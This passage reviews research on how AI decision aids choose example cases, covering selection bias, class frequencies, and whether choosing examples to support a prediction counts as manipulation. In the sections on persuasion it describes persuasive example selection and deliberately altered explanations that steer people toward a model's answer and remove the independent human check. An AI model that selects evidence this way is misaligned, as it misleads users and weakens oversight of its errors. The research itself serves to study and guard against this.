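Random selection would give the right averages but is a poor way to find examples that resemble the new case. The new cases are also a fair sample of what the person will meet, but they are unlabeled, so they don't directly show what each class looks like.

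### One example per class hides how common each class is

Suppose 18 of the 20 cases nearest to a new case are A and two are B. If these neighbours are a fair guide, the new case has about a 90% chance of being an A. Neutral selection shows one A and one B, just as it would if the neighbours had split 10–10.

Even a full count can mislead when the collection has a different mix of classes from the cases people will judge. The chest X-ray collection, for example, is split about evenly between pneumonia and normal X-rays. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has pneumonia, normal X-rays would outnumber pneumonia X-rays by nine to one. To match that clinic, each pneumonia X-ray in the collection should count for a ninth as much as a normal one. If 18 of a new patient's 20 nearest neighbours showed pneumonia, those 18 would carry the same weight as the two normal ones, and the chance of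 pneumonia would be about 50% rather than 90%.

### Do people allow for the cases they don't see?

People have to judge the world from samples, which tend to favour whatever is close or salient. In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000), the psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued that people mostly don't correct for this because they lack the ability to understand and control for it, so a bias in the sample passes into the judgement. Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell add in *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making* that a distorted judgement need not reflect any fault in memory or reasoning. A person could therefore reason sensibly from the examples on a screen and still get the wrong picture of the data.

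*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested how people handle a selected sample when they know the selection rule. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every other number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show. Participants had to answer questions about the procedure correctly before beginning.

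In one round, people who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and including them lowers the estimate to 110. A comparison group saw a 70 in place of each missing number and answered 109.8 on average. The people who had to work out the missing numbers answered 119.4 on average, about halfway between the correct estimate of 110 and the visible average of 130.

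That halfway figure is an average of two different kinds of people. Enke scored each answer from 0, for fully allowing for the missing numbers, to 1, for ignoring them. Among participants who followed a consistent approach, 87% were at one of these two ends. Most people could have made the correction, since almost 80% gave the right answer when asked directly what numbers above or below 100 would average. Many of them apparently didn't think about the missing numbers at all.

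People who had already practiced for six rounds, seeing the true answer after each pair, did no better. An on-screen reminder to pay attention to the hidden numbers helped, cutting the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

People also forgot the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to average, although the correction was no harder. Medical images may pose the same problem, since comparing chest X-rays tires laypeople and probably leaves them little attention for X-rays that aren't on the screen.

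People also neglect selection in less artificial tasks. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong evidence of this in an investment game where people could learn from others' results.

### When does explaining the selection help?

Other experiments had more hopeful results. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) asked 100 students to imagine exploring an island where some animals have a fictional substance, plaxium, in their blood. Some students saw 20 small birds, all with plaxium, and estimated how many animals of other kinds would have it.

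Half of these students read that the expedition had sampled only small birds, so the absence of other animals was no evidence about whether those animals had plaxium. The other half read that the expedition had kept only animals whose blood tested positive for plaxium. Any kind of animal could have tested positive, so finding only small birds suggests that other animals lack plaxium. The second group did expect plaxium in fewer animals of other kinds than the first group did, although both groups had seen the same birds.

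In a second experiment, with 225 people and rocks instead of birds, explaining the selection rule had no clear effect after people had seen two rocks but a strong effect after six and twelve. Many AI displays show just two examples at a time, so knowing the rule might do little on the first few screens.

People also overlooked some of the hidden cases. If the expedition kept only animals with plaxium, many small birds without it could be missing from the sample. Hayes and colleagues compared people's answers with a statistical model of ideal reasoning and found that people seemed less likely than an ideal reasoner to consider this possibility.

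Explaining how examples were selected can work even after people have seen them. Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Changing your mind about the data*, repeated the bird task with 281 people and explained the selection either before or after most of the sample. The timing made little difference. In later experiments, people could also drop a wrong explanation and reason from the right one. An earlier study by Ransom and colleagues had found that late explanations had less effect, but it used unfamiliar material such as rocks from an invented planet. The 2024 paper suggests that familiar animals made the late explanation easier to apply. Chest X-rays may be similarly unfamiliar to laypeople, so a late explanation may help them less.

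The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the students only had to expect plaxium in more or fewer kinds of animal, while Enke's participants had to work out a number. People who know the selection rule may adjust their judgement in the right direction, but not by enough.

Correcting for selection could be even harder with an AI display. Enke's participants could work out that a missing number was probably about 70. Someone who knows that an X-ray is the furthest of about 950 can tell that it is unusual and that they should discount it, but they can't tell by how much because they don't know how much the others vary.

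When nobody explains how examples were selected, users' assumptions about the selection also affect what they infer. People usually generalise more widely from varied examples than from similar ones, but Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, found that this depends on believing that someone helpful chose the examples. Users might well assume that a decision aid's examples were chosen to teach them, when the policy selected them only by their distance from one case.

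Experience may give users some protection against misleading examples. In *Censor Detection* (Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp, 2021), the model that best explained people's judgements averaged their prior beliefs with the sample they saw. If so, a radiologist who has seen thousands of X-rays should be harder to mislead than a layperson. However, the model failed when people had seen only a few observations, and AI systems usually show only a few examples.

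All of this evidence comes from tasks involving numbers, investments, and fictional animals and rocks. The experiments on AI displays described earlier measured people's decisions, their reliance on the model or their opinion of it, but not what they came to believe about the data. The size of the distortion in AI-assisted decisions is therefore still unknown. Researchers could measure it fairly easily by asking people, at the end of a session, to pick out a typical case from each class and estimate how common each class is.

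### Counting the neighbours

Showing the counts is the most direct way to restore lost frequencies. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes a display for classifying single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The display finds the 50 training beats nearest to the new one and shows a bar chart of their labels. It also shows the 50 beats as a row of coloured dots ordered by similarity, and users can select any stretch of the row to see those beats overlaid.

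Eleven physicians and three medical students tried this display and a baseline that gave the predicted class, its probability and highlighted parts of the beat. Each person judged 12 beats with each display, and the model was wrong on four of them. They agreed with 48% of the wrong predictions when they could see the neighbours and 73% with the baseline. They agreed with correct predictions about equally often (70% and 64%).

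This is a large difference, but it rests on only 56 judgements of wrong predictions per display. Participants who didn't agree with the prediction often didn't reject it either, but wanted more information about the patient first. The experiment also didn't test the counts separately from the rest of the display, so the overlaid heartbeats may have caused most of the difference.

In one case, seeing the heartbeats was more useful than seeing the counts. Most of the neighbours of an abnormal beat were normal, so the bar chart pointed to the wrong answer. A participant noticed that the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, while the new beat and its abnormal neighbours did not. The participant went against the majority and correctly judged the beat abnormal.

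The make-up of the training data may explain errors like this. Normal beats were 89.3% of the collection and supraventricular ectopic beats, a type of early heartbeat, were only 2.7%, so normal beats had about 33 times as many chances to appear as neighbours. That is reasonable if new patients have the same mix, but the researchers tested equal numbers of beats from each of the four classes. For those beats, an even split between normal and supraventricular neighbours would in principle have favoured supraventricular by about 33 to 1.

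When the neighbours looked unlike the new beat, participants didn't realise that the collection might have too few beats of the right kind until the researchers explained it afterwards. Suresh and colleagues conclude that systems that display neighbours should tell users how the training data are distributed and what that distribution implies. Counts of neighbours describe only the data around one case, so users also need the overall proportions.

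### Showing typical cases

Counts don't address the problem of outliers, for which Liu and colleagues point to work on prototypes, examples that represent the data as a whole. In 2016, Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed that a display should combine prototypes with "criticisms", which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. People can then see what is usual without assuming that every case looks like that.

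In the collection with classes centred on 0 and 4, the prototypes would be an A near 0 and a B near 4. A person who drew the boundary halfway between them would correctly put it at 2. The B cases at 0.8 and 7.2 could still appear as criticisms, and the person would know they were unusual.

A single prototype works badly when a class contains several distinct types. Each class in the butterfly experiment had two species, so one typical butterfly would leave out one of them. Suresh and colleagues cite research on medical images in which examples of the predicted class confused physicians when that class varied a lot. Prototypes also don't show how common each class is, unless the display states how many cases each one represents. They help little in close cases, where the person needs to see cases like the new one.

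### Stating how common each class is

A display could state the proportions, but people may not connect them with how the examples were chosen. Hayes and colleagues tested this in two further experiments, in which all the sampled rocks were small. If large rocks are rare, their absence from the sample is unsurprising, even when the robot collecting the rocks was looking for plaxium in rocks of any size. People who know that large rocks are rare should be less quick to conclude that those rocks lack plaxium.

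In the first of these experiments, 789 people read that one size of rock was very rare and saw a picture of six rocks of one size and one of the other. They had to answer a question about the proportions correctly before continuing. They used the proportions, expecting plaxium in more of the large rocks when large rocks were rare. But there was no clear sign that they combined this information with what they knew about the selection, and three similar experiments gave essentially the same result.

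The last experiment changed the ratio from 6:1 to about 25:1 and added a screen showing the two sizes in side-by-side columns. This time people did combine the two facts. Because the ratio and the screen changed together, the experiment can't show which one made the difference. A line of text saying that most patients have normal X-rays may not be enough, even for people who read and remember it.

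## When does selecting examples become manipulation?

A reasonable test for manipulation is whether the examples would still sway someone who knew the policy used to choose them. Liu and colleagues instead distinguish between examples that come from the model behind the prediction and examples that come from another model. Their distinction rules out one kind of deception but still allows persuasive selection.

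### Justification and persuasion

Suppose a hospital uses one network to label X-rays and a second, trained only on which X-rays people find alike, to pick the supporting examples. The second network would search for an equally convincing match whether the first network predicted pneumonia or "normal". Liu and colleagues call this persuasion rather than justification, and warn that it could mislead or even deceive people.

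They want a justification to be both faithful and interpretable. It is faithful if the policy measures distances in the representation that produced the prediction, and interpretable if people also see the example as similar. These demands conflict when the model relies on something people overlook. For instance, if a classifier recognised pneumonia by a faint texture, the faithful example would share that texture but might otherwise look different, while the X-ray that looked most similar might lack the texture.

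Choosing examples only by how similar they look to people can make decisions less accurate. In their experiment with simulated insects, Liu and colleagues trained a network only on the similarity judgements of the reader who compared tails and textures, then used it to find the nearest insect of each species. With these examples, the reader was right 56.8% of the time, compared with about 75% when the neighbours came from an ordinary classifier. For another reader, whose sense of similarity fitted the species perfectly, the similarity-only network gave better results (100% against 92.9%). How much the two demands conflict therefore depends on which features people look at.

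Liu and colleagues try to meet both demands with a single network, though they accept that it may not be possible to do both perfectly. Herman's *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) gives an earlier warning that applies to this approach. It distinguishes descriptive explanations, which represent the model as accurately as possible, from persuasive ones, which suit people's thinking and preferences in order to build trust (as summarised in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, 2024). Herman worried that researchers who optimise explanations for human approval could build human biases into them. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) adds that very simple explanations can lead people to dangerous conclusions, and recommends letting users trade simplicity for completeness.

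Even a faithfully chosen nearest neighbour explains less about a prediction than it seems to. An ordinary classifier doesn't look up past cases when it makes a prediction, and every new X-ray, even a healthy person's, has a nearest pneumonia X-ray. Having a nearest match is therefore not evidence for the prediction, although a very close match may be.

Persuasive selection can be both faithful and interpretable in this sense. It uses the distances of the network that made the prediction, and people can see those distances too if the representation is human-compatible. The problem is the selection rule, which picks examples to make the predicted label look right.

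### Is human accuracy the right goal?

Liu and colleagues argue that case-based decision support should not simply maximise human accuracy, because a policy for selecting examples could do that by nudging or manipulating people. They prefer neutral selection because it leaves people to make their own decisions.

There is a good case for choosing persuasive examples. With examples selected using human-compatible representations, laypeople were right on 79.1% of chest X-rays when the examples were neutral and 90.0% when they were persuasive. Most patients would presumably prefer the higher accuracy. Neutral selection also steers people, since showing the second-nearest case from each class instead of the nearest can reverse an answer. If every selection policy steers people, a designer might as well choose the one that produces the most right answers.

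But if accuracy were all that mattered, the hospital wouldn't need the layperson, because the model alone was right more than 95% of the time. The usual reason to keep a person is to have an independent check, and steering that person can remove that check.

Suppose a model is right on 950 of 1,000 X-rays, a person shown neutral examples is right on 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. Whenever they disagree, the hospital asks a radiologist, who is always right. Suppose also that a person shown persuasive examples always gives the model's answer.

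| | Neutral examples | Persuasive examples |
|---|---|---|
| Person's right answers | 800 | 950 |
| Cases sent to the radiologist | 230 | 0 |
| Model errors caught | 40 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Errors left at the end | 10 | 50 |

Persuasive selection raises the person's accuracy from 80% to 95%, but it lowers the hospital's accuracy from 99% to 95%. The check requires the radiologist to read 230 X-rays. It would also catch fewer errors in practice, because neutral examples come from the model's own representation and the person would make some of the same errors as the model. If the person caught only half of the model's errors, 25 would remain, half as many as with persuasive examples.

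The result depends on someone comparing the two answers. If the person's answer is final and nobody looks at the model's, persuasive selection leaves 50 errors and neutral selection leaves 200. Liu and colleagues' claim is therefore strong where the person provides a second opinion, but much weaker where an inexperienced person makes the final decision.

Even then, the hospital could show the prediction and advise people to follow it. People might reject good advice that they would have accepted if it had looked like their own conclusion, but this remaining argument for steering them is an argument for manipulating them.

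Every policy for selecting examples steers users, but only persuasive selection chooses examples to support the AI's prediction. When that prediction is wrong, users therefore see misleading evidence for it.

Economic theory gives some support to designers who want to limit a person's influence. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a designer who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or leave the decision to someone with private information but different priorities. For example, a social worker might investigate too few reports of child maltreatment because investigations are burdensome. Suppose the designer would investigate any report with at least a 30% chance of maltreatment, but the social worker only those with at least 60%. Leaving the decision to the social worker helps only if their private information could lower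 the estimate below 30% or raise it above 60%, because in between, the designer would investigate and the social worker would not.

Xu shows that requiring a human in the loop can make some decisions worse, and that it can be best for the algorithm to reveal less about one of the two possible outcomes. But everyone in Xu's model knows how the algorithm produces its predictions, and the reason for withholding information is a conflict of priorities. The model therefore doesn't justify steering a layperson who wants the right diagnosis and doesn't know how the policy picks examples.

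### When can selected evidence be better than random evidence?

Economists study a similar problem in which one side chooses what evidence to show and the other decides. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether the highest results from a large sample are more or less informative than the same number of results picked at random. The person deciding knows the large sample's size and that the results shown are its highest.

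Suppose a drug has an unknown effect θ, and each patient's result is θ plus random noise. The researcher tests *k* patients and reports only the best result:

reported result = θ + the largest of *k* noise terms.

If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 results averages about 3.2 above θ. A reader who knows this can subtract 3.2. The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with 1 for a randomly chosen patient's result, so the selected result is much more informative.

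With exponential noise, which has a longer upper tail, selection makes the evidence worse. The best of 1,000 results has a standard deviation of about 1.28, compared with 1 for a random patient. Di Tillio and colleagues proved that, for a single reported result, the effect of selection on an informed reader depends on *F*, the function that gives the probability that the noise falls below a given value. A larger *k* always helps the reader if −log *F* is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards, and always hurts if the logarithm curves upwards. If the logarithm is a straight line, selection makes no difference.

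How much the reader benefits depends on whether they correct for the selection. Someone who mistook the best of 1,000 patients for a typical one would overestimate the drug's effect by 3.2. An earlier version of the paper, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), considers "unwary" readers like this one. They generally do worse than readers who allow for selection. But if the noise follows a bell curve and they are initially reluctant to approve the drug, they can still do better than they would with random evidence, because the inflated result can prevent more harm from wrong rejections than it causes through wrong approvals.

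The argument for well-meant steering is that hidden selection can help people whose starting point makes them too cautious, but a designer would have to know that about them. Real readers also may not behave as the theory assumes. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested a similar game in the laboratory. Participants in the researcher's role always gained from being able to manipulate the evidence, while those judging it departed significantly from the theory's predictions.

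Only part of this theory applies to case-based decision support. Even the best result among 1,000 patients provides information about the drug, because the drug's effect is part of every result. The other-class example furthest from the new case provides very little information about that case, so it isn't good evidence even if the decision-maker allows for how it was selected.

### Readers who ignore selection and readers who allow for it

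*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks a few facts about a new case for a person to read, such as the key points of a job application. A naive reader takes the facts at face value, while a sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm picked them. Guo and Spiess show that the best way to pick facts for one kind of reader can be very bad for the other.

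In a version of their example, a case has two numbers. The small number is 0 or 1 and the large number is 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can show only one number, and the reader has to estimate both. Suppose it shows the small number when the sum is odd and the large number when the sum is even.

A sophisticated reader who sees that the small number is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the large number must be 0. The same reasoning works for every combination, so this reader never makes a mistake. A naive reader who sees the same 1 can only guess 4.5 for the large number, for a squared error of 20.25. When the algorithm shows the large number, the naive reader guesses 0.5 for the small one, for a squared error of 0.25. The naive reader's average squared error is 10.25.

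Always showing the large number would reduce the naive reader's error to 0.25, so the error under the clever policy is 41 times as large as it needs to be. Replacing the 9 with larger and larger odd numbers increases the gap without limit.

A policy designed for naive readers can also leave sophisticated readers with more error than necessary. If each of the two numbers is either 0 or 9, the best policy for naive readers is to show the same one every time, which leaves an average squared error of 20.25 for both kinds of reader. Showing the first number when the two match and the second when they differ would let a sophisticated reader work out both.

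Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, partly because the best policies for sophisticated ones can be extremely hard to compute. They also find that naive readers can do worse with more information. In a simulation with 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, a naive reader estimated each home's characteristics and value. If the error from showing nothing is set to 1, the error was 0.236 when the reader saw all 43 facts other than the value, and 0.160 when the reader saw only 10 facts chosen separately for each home.

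The algorithm had each home's recorded value when it chose the facts, so it could pick ones that moved the reader's estimate towards that value. This is steering, and it helped because that value was the correct answer. A classifier has only its prediction, so the same approach would steer people towards the prediction whether it was right or wrong.

The distinction between naive and sophisticated readers also applies to examples, as does the warning that a display can mislead people even though everything on it is true. A naive reader takes a persuasive screen as strong evidence for one label, while a sophisticated reader sees little more than a disguised prediction. The paper's calculations don't apply directly, because they use facts about the new case, and past examples aren't facts about that case. Guo and Spiess also assume that readers know how common each combination of facts is,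 which a layperson looking at X-rays does not. They further assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, leaving conflicts of interest for later work.

### Does more persuasion mean more reliance?

An experiment suggests that a designer's intention to persuade does not reliably predict how a written explanation affects people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model that was right on roughly 70% of the cases. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation written by the model in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

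Marusich and colleagues expected people to follow the model more often as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed it significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but the extremely persuasive explanations did not clearly raise reliance further, and reliance appeared to taper off. Average accuracy was about the same with every display.

The extra reliance didn't make people more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because, with explanations, people followed more of the wrong predictions, an increase at least as large as that for right ones. Those who saw the extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide.

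Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could have become wary of a model that gave forceful explanations and was often wrong. The extreme explanations also used exaggerated and manipulative language, which people may have recognised as an attempt to persuade them. Two real X-rays shown side by side have no such language to alert people, so persuasive selection could be harder to resist than persuasive writing.

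Marusich and colleagues tested only explanations that supported the model's actual prediction, not deceptive ones. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) found that deliberately altered explanations easily swayed people's decisions, whether the aim was helpful or harmful, and that people often noticed nothing unusual.

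## Which design principles limit the harm?

Designers can't count on users to notice when examples are misleading. The most promising remedy so far is to show typical members of the predicted class instead of those nearest to the case being decided. In one experiment, this made people doubt the model's wrong predictions more without increasing their doubt about correct ones. Most of the other proposals rest on small studies or on argument alone, and several make people reject more of the model's correct predictions.

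### Choose typical cases

Showing the most similar example from the predicted class is a weak check on a prediction, because a class with hundreds of members will often contain an atypical one that resembles the case. A typical member is a stronger check because it is harder to match.

On the line from 0 to 10 used earlier, the class B cases are at 6, 7 and 9.5. Suppose the model wrongly predicts B for the new case at 5.2. Justification shows the B case at 6, which is 0.8 away, so a reader who accepts any prediction with an example within 1 accepts the mistake. The same reader would reject it if shown the middle B case, at 7, which is 1.8 away. But this reader would also reject a correct prediction of A if shown the middle A case, at 3, which is 2.2 away. Typical examples therefore help only if the cases a model gets wrong look less typical of the predicted class than the cases it gets right.

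Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, developed a way to find typical cases for image classifiers. It has six steps:

1. For each training image, find the patches that most affected the model's classification. A standard tool called LIME does this by altering parts of the image and recording how the output changes.
2. For each class, pool the patches from 1,000 images and keep the ones that recur.
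3. Blank out each remaining patch across many images of the class and measure how much the model's confidence changes, using a second tool called SAGE. Discard the patches that make little difference.
4. Sort the remaining patches into seven groups by shape, keep the most important patch in each group, and drop any that largely overlap.
5. Build a prototype of the class by taking the median value of each pixel over all its training images.
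6. Score every training image in the predicted class by how much it differs from the prototype inside the chosen patches, and show the three with the lowest scores.

The score is the sum of squared differences in brightness between the prototype and a training image, counting only pixels inside the patches. If the prototype has brightness 0.9 and 0.8 at two pixels in a patch, a training image with 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.01, and one with 0.4 and 0.8 scores 0.25.

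This score doesn't use the new image, which affects the choice of examples only through its predicted class. Every image that the model classifies as a 4 could therefore get the same three 4s. Ford and Keane describe the method both as ranking the whole class and as re-ranking neighbours that an ordinary search has found. If it ranks the whole class, it is closer to showing a fixed set of prototypes than to searching for similar cases.

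In a test of the method, 98 English speakers judged handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Each person saw 36 digits, half of which the model had misread. Each digit appeared beside three examples from the predicted class. One group saw the nearest neighbours and the other the feature-guided examples. People rated how correct each prediction was on a five-point scale.

| | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
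|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Mistaken judgements | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.68 seconds | 12.93 seconds |

The drop of 0.34 points for wrong predictions is about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Both groups judged the same model and saw three examples from the same class, so the drop is clearly due to the selection policy, the only thing that differed. The bird experiments described earlier also changed the classifier or the number of pictures per species.

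People didn't rate the feature-guided examples as more helpful, and they didn't trust the system any more or less. A designer who chose between the two policies by asking users which they preferred would have missed the difference.

An average rating of 2.49 is only about half a point below the middle of the scale, so many people remained unsure about the model's mistakes or believed them. Every group in the experiment saw examples, so showing typical examples might still be worse than showing none.

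Ford and Keane also used only one simple dataset, in which every digit is clean and centred. A pixel-by-pixel median makes sense for images that line up like this. It would produce a blur from photographs of butterflies taken at different angles. Chest X-rays line up better than butterfly photographs, but nobody has tried the method on them.

### Choose cases between the new one and the boundary

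An older idea also moves away from the nearest neighbour, but in the opposite direction, towards the class boundary. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argued that the most convincing past case often lies between the new case and that boundary.

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, use drink-driving to show why some past cases support a decision better than others. Suppose a program judges that a woman who has drunk six units of alcohol is over the legal limit. It could cite a woman of the same weight who had eaten the same meal and was over the limit after seven units. That doesn't show that six units is too much, since the limit might fall between six and seven. A similar woman who was over the limit after only five units is much better support, because six units should then be too much as well. *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in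 Case-Based Reasoning* calls this an a fortiori argument, meaning one that applies with even more force to the new case.

In principle, such arguments also protect against wrong predictions. If the woman is really under the limit, nobody just like her who drank less can be over it. A policy that required such a case would therefore have none to show in support of a wrong prediction that she is over, provided that the past labels are right and each fact pushes the answer in a known direction. Some correct predictions very close to the boundary would also lack a supporting case, so an empty search would suggest a close call but not prove a mistake.

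Existing systems don't make use of this. Doyle and colleagues' original method needs an expert to specify, for each fact and each class, how a past case's usefulness changes as its value for that fact moves away from the new case's. With five facts and two classes, the expert may have to specify ten curves. KLEOR avoids this work by using only distances. It finds the other-class example nearest to the new case, then shows the predicted-class example closest to that one. Two stricter versions also require the example shown to be closer to the new case than the other-class example is, either overall or on as many facts as possible.

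Suppose the new case on the line is at 3.5 and the model predicts A. The nearest A is at 3, but KLEOR would find the B at 6 and then show the A closest to it, at 4.5. The three versions of KLEOR found no suitable case for between 20% and 41% of new cases, and showed the nearest example of the predicted class instead. A message that no stronger case exists might have been more useful, but Cummins and Bridge didn't check whether the model's predictions tended to be wrong in these cases.

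The evidence concerns how convincing the examples are. In an early test that Cummins and Bridge summarise, an expert preferred the case nearer the boundary to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. Cummins and Bridge then asked 30 staff and students in their department to compare pairs of explanations based on data from 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs. Participants preferred the simplest version of KLEOR to the expert-designed method by 27 to 2. However, no pair included the nearest neighbour, and every prediction was correct. Choosing more convincing examples could easily increase over-reliance when the prediction is wrong.

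Mislabelled cases tend to sit near the decision boundary, so choosing examples from there makes picking one more likely. A single convincing case can also hide how uncertain a prediction is. Cummins and Bridge describe a program that takes a weighted vote of three neighbours. Two neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.4, outvote a much closer one with a similarity of 0.75, by 0.8 to 0.75. They call an explanation that hides such a narrow result misleading and possibly dangerous, and suggest showing a case for each of the close competing answers.

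Written explanations may also help. The system in *A Knowledge-Light Mechanism for Explanation in Case-Based Reasoning* adds text that explains why a past case supports the prediction or which of its details don't. Doyle (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, found that explanation made a system for treating bronchiolitis, a viral infection in young children, more useful to practitioners. But this finding doesn't show that explanation led them to accept fewer of the system's mistakes.

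Boundary cases seem best suited to tabular data where it is obvious how each fact affects the outcome, as with alcohol and body weight. A layperson can't tell which of two X-rays is the more marginal case of pneumonia, so they couldn't follow an argument based on a boundary case. Where they can be used, boundary cases could make up for a weakness of typical ones. A typical person over the limit may have drunk 12 units, which would make a correct prediction that someone who drank six is also over the limit look doubtful.

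### Let users question the examples

A user who can ask for other cases depends less on the examples the policy shows first. When a persuasive screen shows an A at 4.5 and a B at 9.5 for a new case at 5.2, a single request for the nearest B would bring up the one at 6, which is almost as close to the new case as the A is.

Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, built a display of this kind for therapists who assess how well stroke patients can move. A neural network rated videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. The display put past cases on a map, with similar ones close together, and highlighted the five nearest to the new patient. Therapists could change that number, click on a case to see the patient, and check how well the model had done on it and how far human therapists had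 agreed. The therapists used the map to learn about the model, and a separate chart of important features to help with the decision.

Sixteen therapists assessed eight cases with this system and eight with a version that had only the chart. They first rated each case without the model's output, then saw it. The output was wrong half the time. The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number out of 100.

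| When the model was wrong | Chart only | Examples and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79 | 86 |
| Score after seeing the model's output | 68 | 79 |
| Change | −11 | −7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the examples improved reliance, but the evidence is weak. The therapists had already scored seven points higher on the cases in the examples condition before seeing any output, so the final scores aren't a fair comparison. The smaller loss with the examples is more relevant, but the counts of decisions barely differ. Therapists agreed with wrong outputs in 4.9% of all decisions with the examples and 5.6% without them, a difference of about one decision when 16 people make eight each.

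The display at least didn't slow therapists down. They averaged 45 seconds per assessment with it and 60 seconds without it. But some were confused about how the interactive parts worked, and the option to ask for another case doesn't protect users who never use it.

### Let people judge first

If people form their own opinion before they see any advice, the advice can't shape their first impression. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of this idea. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a model that was right 92.5% of the time. The screen showed no past cases, so the results apply to example displays only by analogy.

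In the first experiment, 80 people either saw the model's answer immediately or could ask for it. Those who could ask did so for about 27% of pairs, and overall accuracy was about the same either way. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the model's mistakes than people who saw its answer immediately, but they also made more mistakes on pairs the model had got right. Because the model was usually right, this under-reliance cancelled out the benefit.

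In the second experiment, all 77 people saw the model's answer, and for some pairs they could also ask how similar the model found the two faces. They asked for about 13% of pairs, and followed the advice less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they already doubted the advice. Since most of the advice was right, these doubts did more harm than good. A button that reveals how close an example is might have the same effect.

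In the third experiment, 86 people had to answer first and saw the model's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their answers. The table gives the results as shares of all decisions.

| | Advice shown immediately | Answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice they had seen | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the model, so saw no advice | Not applicable | 1.92% |
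| Total agreement with wrong predictions | 2.12% | 2.82% |
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Answering first cut over-reliance by more than half if the term means being persuaded by the advice to make a mistake, but raised it by a third if it means ending up with the model's wrong answer. The model was wrong on 7.5% of pairs, so people agreed with about 28% of its mistakes when they saw advice immediately and 38% when they answered first. People who answered first and made the same mistake as the model got no warning.

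The difference in overall accuracy wasn't significant. Under-reliance fell in this experiment, but people still kept a wrong answer 41% of the time when the model's answer was right. They were better at resisting bad advice, keeping a right answer 84% of the time when the model's answer was wrong.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't stop similar examples from increasing over-reliance, since they did so in the 12-bird experiment even though everyone answered first. The strongest reason to ask for a first answer may be that it records what people would have decided alone, which shows whether the advice changed their decisions.

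### Test the policy on the model's mistakes

Designers can start testing an example-selection policy without participants. For each known AI mistake, they can list the examples the policy would show and check which label a reader would choose by going with the most similar example. The chest X-ray experiment had so few errors that this would have taken an afternoon. The test would have shown how often persuasive selection shifted the evidence from the correct label to the wrong one, but not how people would have reacted.

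Tests of a policy for choosing examples should use the model's own mistakes. Experimenters sometimes invent errors by replacing a correct prediction with a wrong one to control the error rate, but this would probably make the policy look safer than it is. When a network itself mistakes one species for another, it has usually placed the new bird close to the wrong species, so a convincing look-alike is available. If an experimenter instead changes the prediction for a bird that the network placed correctly, the nearest example of the wrong species may look nothing like it.

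A report on how people behave with a selection policy should include at least:

- their accuracy on cases the model gets right and, separately, on cases it gets wrong
- results at the error rate that users will really meet, with the number of wrong predictions that people judged
- the same figures for people who saw the prediction without examples, and ideally for people who had no help.

None of the bird, X-ray or Kannada experiments meets all three requirements.

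A realistic error rate is expensive. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong predictions under one policy and 40% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a study needs about 385 judgements of wrong predictions for each policy. If each participant judges 40 cases, the number of participants per policy depends heavily on how often the model is wrong:

| Share of predictions that are wrong | Wrong predictions per participant | Participants per policy |
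|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | About 20 |
| 7.5%, as in the face-matching experiments | 3 | About 130 |
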